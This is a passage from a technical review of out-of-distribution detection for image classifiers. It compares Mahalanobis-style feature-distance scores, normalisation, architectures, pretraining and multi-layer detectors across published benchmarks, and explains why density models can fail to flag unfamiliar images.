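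Other detectors use the class directions that neural collapse produces. *NECO* (2023) combines the highest class score with a measure of how an image's features relate to the main directions of the training features. *MahaVar* adds a term to the normalised Mahalanobis score, the variance of an image's distances to all the class averages. This variance is high for an image at one corner of the triangle, which is close to one class and equally far from the other two, and zero for an image equally far from all three.

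Under full neural collapse, the variance term has a simple meaning. Suppose z has length 1 and the class averages have length R and are centred on the origin. The squared distance from z to μ_c is 1 + R² − 2z·μ_c, and only the last part differs between classes. Working out its variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_c\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\lVert Pz\rVert^2$$

where P projects z onto the directions spanned by the class averages. With ordinary distances, the term therefore measures how much of the feature vector lies in the class directions. *MahaVar* found this share to be higher on average for ID images than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

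The practical gain is modest. On CIFAR-100, the variance term raised the AUROC from 82.8 to 83.8. On ImageNet, it added 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 but only 0.3 for a ViT-B, whose 768-dimensional feature space is too small for 1,000 classes to form the full symmetric arrangement. The variance alone averaged an AUROC of just 59.9 on ImageNet. Published scores for this family of methods also vary considerably between studies. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with iNaturalist as the OOD set, Liu and Qin report an AUROC of 92.4 for *NECO*, while Peng and colleagues report 69.4.

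### Reading an earlier layer

Another option is to use features from before the last layer, which usually collapse less. This works with an existing network, so it avoids retraining with spectral normalisation. It can help only if the earlier layer still has differences between inputs that the last layer has lost or made hard to find.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* combines the last layer's 512 features with 128 from an earlier layer, which should respond more to texture and colour. Its default detector had an AUROC of 91.6 on SVHN and 99.8 on noise, compared with 89.9 and 98.6 for a version that used only the last layer. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal (89.6 and 89.7). These are again single runs, but it makes sense that texture and colour would help more with SVHN's house numbers than with CIFAR-100's new objects in similar photographs.

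FeatureNorm, which scores images by the length of an intermediate layer's output, had a similar imbalance. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Haas and colleagues cite an AUROC of 97.8 on SVHN but only 74.5 on CIFAR-100. The method uses the layer that best separates training images from copies with shuffled patches, so choosing the layer requires no real OOD data. But this test favours layers that respond to disrupted image structure, and an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar animal isn't disrupted in that way.

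## How well feature distances detect unfamiliar images

People usually train image classifiers for accuracy alone, so a detector added later must use whatever features result. Large comparisons of these networks show how often those features are good enough to detect unfamiliar images. The comparisons cover far more networks than the experiments on spectral normalisation, but the networks usually differ in several ways at once.

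In 2018, Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.1 on SVHN with a CIFAR-10 network and an extended version of the Mahalanobis score, so far-OOD detection on small images was nearly solved. Near-OOD detection was still less accurate. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the best published AUROC was about 85 until Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reached 96 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They kept the Mahalanobis score but changed the network to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. The network was pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96.

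### The same score on 44 networks

The Mahalanobis score works better on some strong networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it on 44 networks with ImageNet as ID data and the five OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark. The two near sets are NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images, and SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k. The three far sets contain plants (iNaturalist), textures, and varied photographs (OpenImage-O).

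A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, so it accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar. A plainer vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In the SwinV2, the average length varied a lot between classes, which violates the assumption that one pooled covariance matrix fits every class.

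Measuring distance with a standard deviation pooled across classes can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in one class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in another. If the classes have equally many images, the pooled standard deviation is 2.15. An unfamiliar image that barely activates the feature has a value near 0. This is about 4 standard deviations from the second class's mean by that class's own spread, but only about 0.93 by the pooled spread.

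The SwinV2 often produced short feature vectors for OOD images, and the Mahalanobis score then failed to flag those images. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images, and got worse when they shortened them. This supports the guess that short feature vectors explain why the Mahalanobis score failed to detect MNIST digits in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Very simple images, such as plain black ones, also tend to have short feature vectors. The SwinV2's FPR95 was above 10% on 10 of 17 sets of such synthetic images, and a transformer pretrained on images with captions had an FPR95 above 10% on 14 of them.

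Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distance, as *MahaVar* also does. With this change, both transformers passed all 17 tests. The next table shows the FPR95, averaged over the near and far sets, for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXtV2 is a modern convolutional network, and the other two are transformers.

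| Network | Near, plain | Near, normalised | Far, plain | Far, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 42.1% | 34.7% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 62.7% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 20.2% |

Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over all 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped all but three, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied little. The largest change was in a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where FPR95 fell from 95.5%, about what a random score would give, to 44.5%. That network's features clearly distinguished many OOD images from ID ones, but the score without normalisation reflected almost none of that difference.

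The fit is still imperfect after normalisation. At the 95% threshold, the SwinV2 detector rejects 5% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 2,500. A random sample of that size would include images from about 918 of the 1,000 classes. The rejected images come from 634 classes when the detector uses plain features and 728 when it uses normalised ones, so it still rejects images from some classes more often than others.

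Full normalisation may also go too far for some networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by a power of its length instead:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The parameter β controls how strongly feature lengths are normalised. Setting it to 0 leaves the features unchanged, setting it to 1 gives them all length 1, and values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. The best β depended on the network and the dataset. It can be chosen without OOD data from the product of two properties of the ID features: the number of directions in which a point's close neighbours spread out, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. Across networks, a lower product went with better detection, and choosing β from this product typically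 beat both no normalisation and full normalisation.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

Some of the remaining errors come from mislabelled test data. Müller and Hein note, citing the NINCO paper, that most of OpenOOD's out-of-distribution sets for ImageNet contain some images of ImageNet classes. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images as in-distribution, the benchmark counts it as an error.

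If a share p of the OOD set is really ID, a perfect detector ranks the true OOD images correctly and the rest at chance, so its AUROC is 1 − p/2. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. With 10% contamination, the best possible AUROC is 95% and the best possible FPR95 is 9.5%. Differences of a point or two between strong detectors may then have little to do with how well they detect unfamiliar images.

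For their CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scenes. For ImageNet, NINCO is the more reliable test because ID objects were removed from it. Normalisation helped by an average of 10.9 points on NINCO, compared with 7.6 across the five sets, so contamination doesn't explain its benefit.

### Does the type of network matter?

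Fort and colleagues compared several types of network after the same kind of pretraining on ImageNet-21k. BiT is a family of large ResNets, and MLP-Mixer works on patches as a vision transformer does but combines them with ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, they found:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax confidence |
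|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5 | 91.9 |

The transformer beat the wide ResNet by 5.4 points at about 91% accuracy. Attention can't be the main reason, since MLP-Mixer did almost as well without it. Residual connections can't be the main reason either, because all four networks have them.

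This advantage disappears in Müller and Hein's results on ImageNet. Among networks of similar accuracy that had no pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the convolutional ones did slightly better with the normalised Mahalanobis score:

| Network | Type | Accuracy | FPR95, five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | convolutional | 85.7% | 34.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | convolutional | 86.1% | 36.2% |
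| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 85.5% | 37.5% |
| DeiT3-L | transformer | 85.8% | 39.7% |
| DeiT3-B | transformer | 85.1% | 46.7% |

On NINCO alone, ConvNeXtV2-L had an FPR95 of 43.0% and DeiT3-L had 50.4%. Among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with accuracies between 87.5% and 87.7%, the order was similar, with 21.0% for ConvNeXtV2-B, 24.7% for the transformer SwinV2-L and 30.1% for DeiT3-L. Even a ResNet-152, a much older design with 82.3% accuracy, had an FPR95 of 38.3%.

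On CIFAR-100, however, Müller and Hein's results agree with those of Fort and colleagues. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the FPR95 averaged over near and far sets was 18.6% for a small vision transformer and 42.7% for a small ConvNeXt. The advantage of transformers may therefore depend on the task, perhaps because CIFAR images are so small, though these two networks may also differ in accuracy.

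The training recipe matters about as much as the type of network. Müller and Hein's collection includes four versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k with different settings. Their FPR95 ranged from 27.5% to 38.2%, and the most accurate version had the worst score. Researchers who compare one transformer with one convolutional network can easily mistake a difference caused by training for an effect of architecture.

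### Class information outside the predicted class's direction

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, report a more specific difference between the two types. They split each feature vector z into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a remainder r at right angles to it:

$$r=z-\frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For each class c, they average the remainders of its training images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a typical direction m_c. For a new image, they take the cosine of the angle between r and the typical direction of the predicted class ĉ. They then compare the average cosine for ID images with that for OOD images:

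$$\Delta=\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\cos(r,m_{\hat c})\bigr]-\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}\bigl[\cos(r,m_{\hat c})\bigr]$$

If the gap Δ is above zero, familiar images resemble their predicted class more than unfamiliar images do, even in a part of the features that doesn't affect that class's score. The gap was 0.267 for a ViT-B and 0.325 for a Swin-B, compared with 0.048 to 0.086 for three convolutional networks.

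Yang, Kim and Bahk remove only one direction, so the remainder still affects the scores from an ImageNet classifier's 999 other weight vectors. In the triangle of three classes, for example, removing the direction of one corner leaves the direction that separates the other two. The paper is therefore wrong to describe the remainder as everything the classifier discards.

The comparison also mixes differences in architecture with differences in training data. Two of the three convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-100, while both transformers were trained on ImageNet. The only convolutional network with the same in-distribution data as the transformers is a ResNet-50, which has a gap of 0.086.

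A larger gap doesn't guarantee better detection. The cosine alone, used as a score, had an average AUROC of 84.3 for the ResNet-50 and 82.3 for the ViT-B, although the ViT-B's gap was three times as large. The Swin-B's average was 88.2. The AUROC also depends on how much the cosines vary within each group, which Δ doesn't measure.

Some of the difference in Δ may come from how the networks produce their features. A ResNet's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and all vectors tend to have a large component in common. Suppose two remainders share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared one and to the other's. Their cosine is 9/10, only 0.1 below that of two identical vectors. Without the shared component, it would be 0. The same difference between images therefore produces a much smaller gap when the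 vectors have a large component in common. Transformer features can be positive or negative, so this effect is probably weaker for them. Subtracting the overall average before computing the cosines would test this explanation.

### How much comes from pretraining

Müller and Hein's collection includes pairs of networks with the same architecture, one with ImageNet-21k pretraining and one without. The FPR95 values below use the normalised Mahalanobis score and average over the five OOD sets:

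| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet only | FPR95 | Accuracy, with ImageNet-21k | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 83.5% | 44.4% | 85.1% | 28.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 86.1% | 36.2% | 88.2% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 48.0% | 84.5% | 28.3% |

The FPR95 fell by an average of 15 points over ten such pairs, about twice the average reduction from normalisation. Near-OOD detection also improved. On NINCO, the FPR95 of ConvNeXtV2-L fell from 43.0% to 18.4%, the best result of any network.

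Pretraining also raised accuracy, but the higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in detection. The small ConvNeXtV2-T with pretraining had 85.1% accuracy and an FPR95 of 28.6%. The larger ConvNeXtV2-B without pretraining had slightly higher accuracy, 85.5%, but a worse FPR95 of 37.5%.

Pretraining on images with captions was about as good as pretraining on labels. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. A ViT-B/16 pretrained with CLIP and then trained on ImageNet labels had an FPR95 of 28.1%, about the same as the ViT-B/16 in the table. The larger ViT-L/14 had an FPR95 of 22.4% and an accuracy of 88.2%, while ConvNeXtV2-L had an FPR95 of 18.8%. SigLIP, a similar method, had an FPR95 of 24.5% and a higher accuracy of 89.4%. Since these networks were also trained on labels afterwards, the figures don't show how good the original CLIP features are.

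Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after pretraining with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses neither labels nor captions. Its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as OOD data was 88.8, above the earlier record of 85. A transformer pretrained with labels, which they stopped early so that its accuracy was about the same, reached 93.1.

Newer self-supervised networks do well without any fine-tuning. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, left the weights of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, unchanged. They fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all ID images together and used the Mahalanobis distance from its centre, so the detector needed no class labels either. To prevent image resolution from giving the answer away, they shrank the images in the CIFAR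 tests to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging them again. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The AUROC values for three sizes of network were:

| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard (near) | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO (near) | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |

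Near-OOD detection improved by 11 to 21 points from the smallest network to the largest, while far-OOD detection declined slightly but remained excellent. This fits the earlier result that DINOv2 features separated other domains almost perfectly but separated new classes within a domain poorly. Larger networks seem to close much of that gap without labels.

Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, a very different detector that trains a small generative model on the features and measures how typical a point is of its surroundings. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the two detectors' average AUROCs differed by 9.3 points with the small DINOv3, 3.7 with the medium one and 0.5 with the large one. The researchers conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks grow. This is plausible for these two detectors and DINOv3, but they don't test whether it holds for other detectors or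 networks.

### Has the network already seen the unfamiliar classes?

The gains from pretraining are hard to interpret because the OOD classes may appear in the pretraining data. The 980 classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on that collection has already learned to recognise them. The transformers used by Fort and colleagues had probably also been trained on images of cars, cats and ships during pretraining, and these are among the CIFAR-10 classes used as OOD inputs.

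*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD detection, raises the same problem for very far OOD data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were better at detecting the dataset's most extreme OOD images, but some of these images come from ImageNet's test set. The networks had already been trained on different pictures of the same kinds of object.

OOD classes can still be hard to detect when the network has seen them in pretraining. With the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 46.9% on SSB-hard, whose classes the network had certainly seen, compared with 1.3% on iNaturalist. To isolate the effect of exposure, a test would need to remove the OOD classes from the pretraining data and train the network again.

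If the detector only has to flag objects outside the classifier's list of classes, the test is fair even if the network saw such objects during pretraining. But if the test is meant to show how well the detector handles objects the network has never seen, the results are probably too optimistic.

### Rankings that change with the network

Yang, Kim and Bahk tested 17 detectors on the same networks. The next table gives average AUROCs for six of these detectors, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, NINCO and SSB-hard as the near out-of-distribution sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the far sets. SCALE rescales the activations before computing the energy score. CORE puts the energy score and the cosine described above on a common scale, then adds them.

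| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B, near | ViT-B, far | Swin-B, near | Swin-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.3 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 89.2 |
| SCALE | 77.8 | 93.2 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 53.2 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 93.8 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 68.0 | 91.8 | 77.8 | 91.2 | 85.4 | 95.4 |
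| CORE | 75.1 | 93.9 | 76.8 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 95.5 |

For far-OOD images, the normalised Mahalanobis score beats softmax confidence by 5 to 8 points on all three networks. For near-OOD images, it is 3 to 4 points better on the transformers but 7 points worse on the ResNet-50. SCALE is the best of the six on near-OOD images with the ResNet-50, but does worse than softmax confidence with the ViT-B. ASH depends even more clearly on the architecture. It sets small activations to zero, which suits the sparse features that ReLU produces, but transformer features aren't sparse. Over eight OOD sets, its AUROC was 83.7 with the ResNet-50 and 36.8 with the ViT-B, much worse than chance.

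Some apparent failures come from the test conditions. On ImageNet, Yang, Kim and Bahk fitted the detectors to only 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. They give the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC of 44.8 with the ViT-B as an example of a catastrophic failure on transformers. With all the training images, its AUROC was 77.8. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score with normalised features barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.8.

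To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes, ranging from the original one to heavy data augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight out-of-distribution datasets that ranged from near to extremely far from ImageNet.

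Detection improved with accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe (rank correlation 0.38), and most of the networks in that range were trained to resist adversarial changes. Above 76.2%, detection got slightly worse on average as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08), and the decline was much steeper for some detectors. SCALE and a similar method, ReAct, rely on particular patterns of activation, and recipes that mix several training images together change these patterns.

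The difficulty of the OOD set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either factor alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors perform poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. A ranking of detectors measured on one network may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another, even if both are ResNet-50s. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no detector performed best on all datasets.

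Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors just flag images that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7, but from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of only 67.7. Nearest neighbours scored 89.1 and 84.0 on the same two comparisons. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7 on both, and its AUROC for separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers was 50.0, no better than chance.

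### Do earlier layers help?

GRAM had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors over the 56 networks, and its performance varied little from network to network. GRAM and ATS, which both use features from shallow to deep layers, were among the three best methods in *ICONIC-444*'s main benchmark.

Combining layers goes back to Lee and colleagues, who computed a Mahalanobis score at every stage of a ResNet and took a weighted sum. On SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 93.9 to 98.4 and lowered the share of house numbers accepted at the 95% threshold from 45.5% to 8.6%. They got a similar gain from the last layer alone by slightly changing each test image's pixels to bring its features closer to the nearest class, which made ID and OOD images easier to separate. Together, the two changes raised the AUROC to 99.1. In a DenseNet, early stages often gave a higher AUROC than the last one, for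 example on Tiny ImageNet and on photographs of scenes, so no single layer was best for every OOD set.

Lee and colleagues tuned the weights of the layers on validation samples. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, avoid this by giving every layer the same weight. At each of several layers, they average the features over all image positions, scale them to length 1 and take the cosine with the nearest class average. The score is the mean of these cosines over the layers:

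$$s(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\max_c\,\cos\bigl(z_\ell(x),\,p_{\ell,c}\bigr)$$

where p_{ℓ,c} is the average for class c at layer ℓ, and a low s(x) marks an image as unfamiliar.

Using features from several layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method averaged an AUROC of 95.0 over five mostly far OOD sets, compared with 91.7 for NNGuide, a strong detector that uses only the last layer. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it beat NNGuide by 4.5 points and the Mahalanobis score by 3.4. It showed no gain with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and ReAct beat it by 3.5 points with a RegNet, another convolutional network. The methods differ in how they compute the score as well as in which layers they use, so the additional layers may not explain all of the gains.

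Combining layers seems to help mainly with far-OOD images. ComboOOD, a detector in Yang, Kim and Bahk's comparison, uses the activations of every layer. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 97.9 on SVHN, compared with 83.5 for the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 76.3, compared with 79.2 for the energy score. FeatureNorm and the two-layer detector in *Don't Collapse Your Features* also helped mainly with far-OOD images, probably because early layers respond more to texture and colour.

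Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. For transformers, Gul and colleagues select and combine informative layers of CLIP-like models, but they note that this works less well when the layers are too similar. Most of the strong results with pretrained transformers use only the last layer.

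## When the difference is in the features and the detector still misses it

A detector fitted only on ID data may miss an unfamiliar image even when the image's features differ from those of ID images. Researchers check for this by comparing the detector with a simple classifier trained on features labelled as ID or OOD.

### Measuring the gap

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) made this comparison for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The last column gives the AUROC of whichever ID-only detector did better, the Mahalanobis score or nearest neighbours.

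| Network | ID data | OOD data | Labelled classifier | ID-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 63.5 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 91.9 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 100.0 | 75.3 |

With the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the detectors did only somewhat better than chance on CIFAR-10, while the labelled classifier separated the two datasets well. Feature collapse therefore explains little of the detectors' failure. Switching to the transformer raised the labelled classifier's AUROC by only 2.4 points but the detector's by 28.4, so on this pair of datasets the transformer mainly makes the difference easier for the detector to find.

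Balachandran also treated some of a network's training classes as OOD. For one CIFAR-10 class, the ResNet-50's best detector had an AUROC of 25.1 when it was fitted on data that included that class and 99.0 when that class was left out. The network and test images stayed the same, so the features did too, and the labelled classifier scored 99.8 both times.

The gap between a labelled classifier and the detectors depends on which detectors are compared. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, attributes a failure to the detectors if a labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 55 and beats the average of 15 detectors by at least 5 points. Two tasks met this criterion, but neither would have met it if the classifier had been compared with the best single detector.

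A high score for the labelled classifier also doesn't prove that it recognises unfamiliar objects. In Balachandran's tests, the classifier separated CIFAR-10 from another image collection, STL-10, with an AUROC of 100, although the two share nine of their ten classes. It must have used some other difference between the datasets, perhaps the sharpness of the images.

### One useful feature among a hundred

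Suppose each image has 101 features. For ID images, the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. OOD images have the same distribution, except that the first feature has mean 3. A classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples learns to use the first feature and reaches an AUROC of 98.3.

As in the earlier example with 512 features, the Mahalanobis score performs poorly because it sums the squares of all the features. With the first feature alone, it would reach 96.7. Adding ten uninformative features lowers this to about 85, and adding a hundred lowers it to about 67.

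More ID data would not help, because the ID cloud looks the same in every direction. Balachandran proves a general version of this. If ID and OOD features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends only on the length of the shift between them, measured in units of the ID spread, and not on its direction. (This holds for a single ID cloud. With several classes, direction matters, since a shift away from one class can lead towards another.)

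A large shift is easy to detect in any direction. If the first feature had a mean of 10 instead of 3, the Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC above 99.9 despite the hundred uninformative features. This is one reason a detector can do well on far-OOD images and poorly on near-OOD ones even if the features separate both.

### Atypical features and different sources

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a feature distance measures whether an input's features are atypical, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different source. A detector that uses this distance can therefore flag a rare ID image with atypical features and miss an OOD image with typical ones.

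Whether an input is atypical also depends on the level of detail. In one of the paper's examples, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs and all breeds of the same animal are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would rate every dog as far more unusual than every cat, which is useless if the aim is to flag other animals.

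The researchers measured how much this matters using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The OOD data were textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from other ImageNet-21k classes. For each pair of model and OOD dataset, they computed the principal directions of the combined ID and OOD features and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to a linear classifier trained with labels.

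A real detector couldn't make this selection, because it requires the OOD images. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images worse, which is good evidence that the useful directions differ between OOD sets.

The paper also reports that the labelled classifier itself sometimes falls short. On ImageNet-OOD, it remained more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC even with the features of the largest DINOv2 network. The classifier was linear, so the paper goes too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. For example, if the OOD features had the same centre as the ID features but twice the spread in each of 100 directions, a linear classifier couldn't separate them at all, but a Mahalanobis score would separate them almost perfectly.

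In a smaller experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than chance. The paper attributes this to overlapping features, based on a plot of the features along their two main directions. But the features could still differ in the other 510 directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network lost the difference between cats and dogs or the detector missed it.

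### Models that discard nothing

If lost information were the only obstacle, an invertible model should detect OOD images well. Normalising flows are invertible networks that turn images into Gaussian noise, so they can compute an exact probability density for any image. Like the invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues, they never map two different images to the same output.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick et al. (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.389, so the model gave them a much higher density than the kind of image it was trained on. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. They found the same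 reversal with two other types of generative model.

Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have a similar average but vary less. Suppose ID inputs have 100 Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The OOD inputs lie closer to the centre, where the ID density is highest, so using low density as the OOD score gives an AUROC of about 1.3%. The score separates the two sets almost completely but ranks them in the wrong order.

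With real images, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured AUROCs of 6.0 and 5.5 for two flows trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. Reversing the score would fix detection for this pair of datasets. But the same flows scored 56.0 and 52.9 with photographs of celebrities as the OOD data, so reversing the score would give below-chance results for that pair.

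They trace the problem to how these flows work. Each layer predicts some pixels from others, and the density is high if the predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow trained on photographs of objects can also predict the large, even areas in a picture of a house number.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 a high density and SVHN a low one, so flows can tell the two apart. But that flow gave celebrity photographs about the same density as CIFAR-10. Discarding information by training a flow on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels, worked better and raised the AUROC for SVHN from 6.0 to 73.3.

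They also prove that maximising the likelihood of the training data doesn't determine which other images should have a low density. Given any bounded density model and a finite set of OOD images, one can build another model with the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at the OOD images. Both models fit the training data equally well, so which one is learned depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

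### Density depends on the coordinates

These failures could come from poor density estimates, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would remain with perfect ones. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the density changes by a factor that depends on how much f stretches space near x:

$$p_Z(z)=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

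If a number x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the first point looks more unusual. If we record x² instead, both points have a density of 1. If we record x⁴, the first has a density of 50 and the second about 0.62, so the second now looks more unusual. All three versions contain the same information, because we can recover x from each.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, any density can be made uniform with an invertible function, so that it no longer distinguishes between points. A common alternative is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log density is unusually high or low. This would solve the example with the smaller standard deviation, but it also fails once the density is uniform.

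Density can still be useful if the coordinates suit the task. Training a classifier produces coordinates that may be better for detection than pixels, but they aren't guaranteed to suit every OOD set. Janiak and colleagues, for example, changed the coordinates by dividing features by a power of their length. For powers below 1, this rescaling is invertible, so it preserves the information in the features, but it changes how well the Mahalanobis score performs.

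A comparison of two densities doesn't have this problem. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But a model of the ID data provides only the denominator, p(x | ID).

The "wrong questions" paper illustrates the consequence with ID values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the correct ID density flags values far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of 85.5, while one that flags only high values gets 92.1. The researchers found something similar with the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions equally,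 the model fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

### When ID data can be enough

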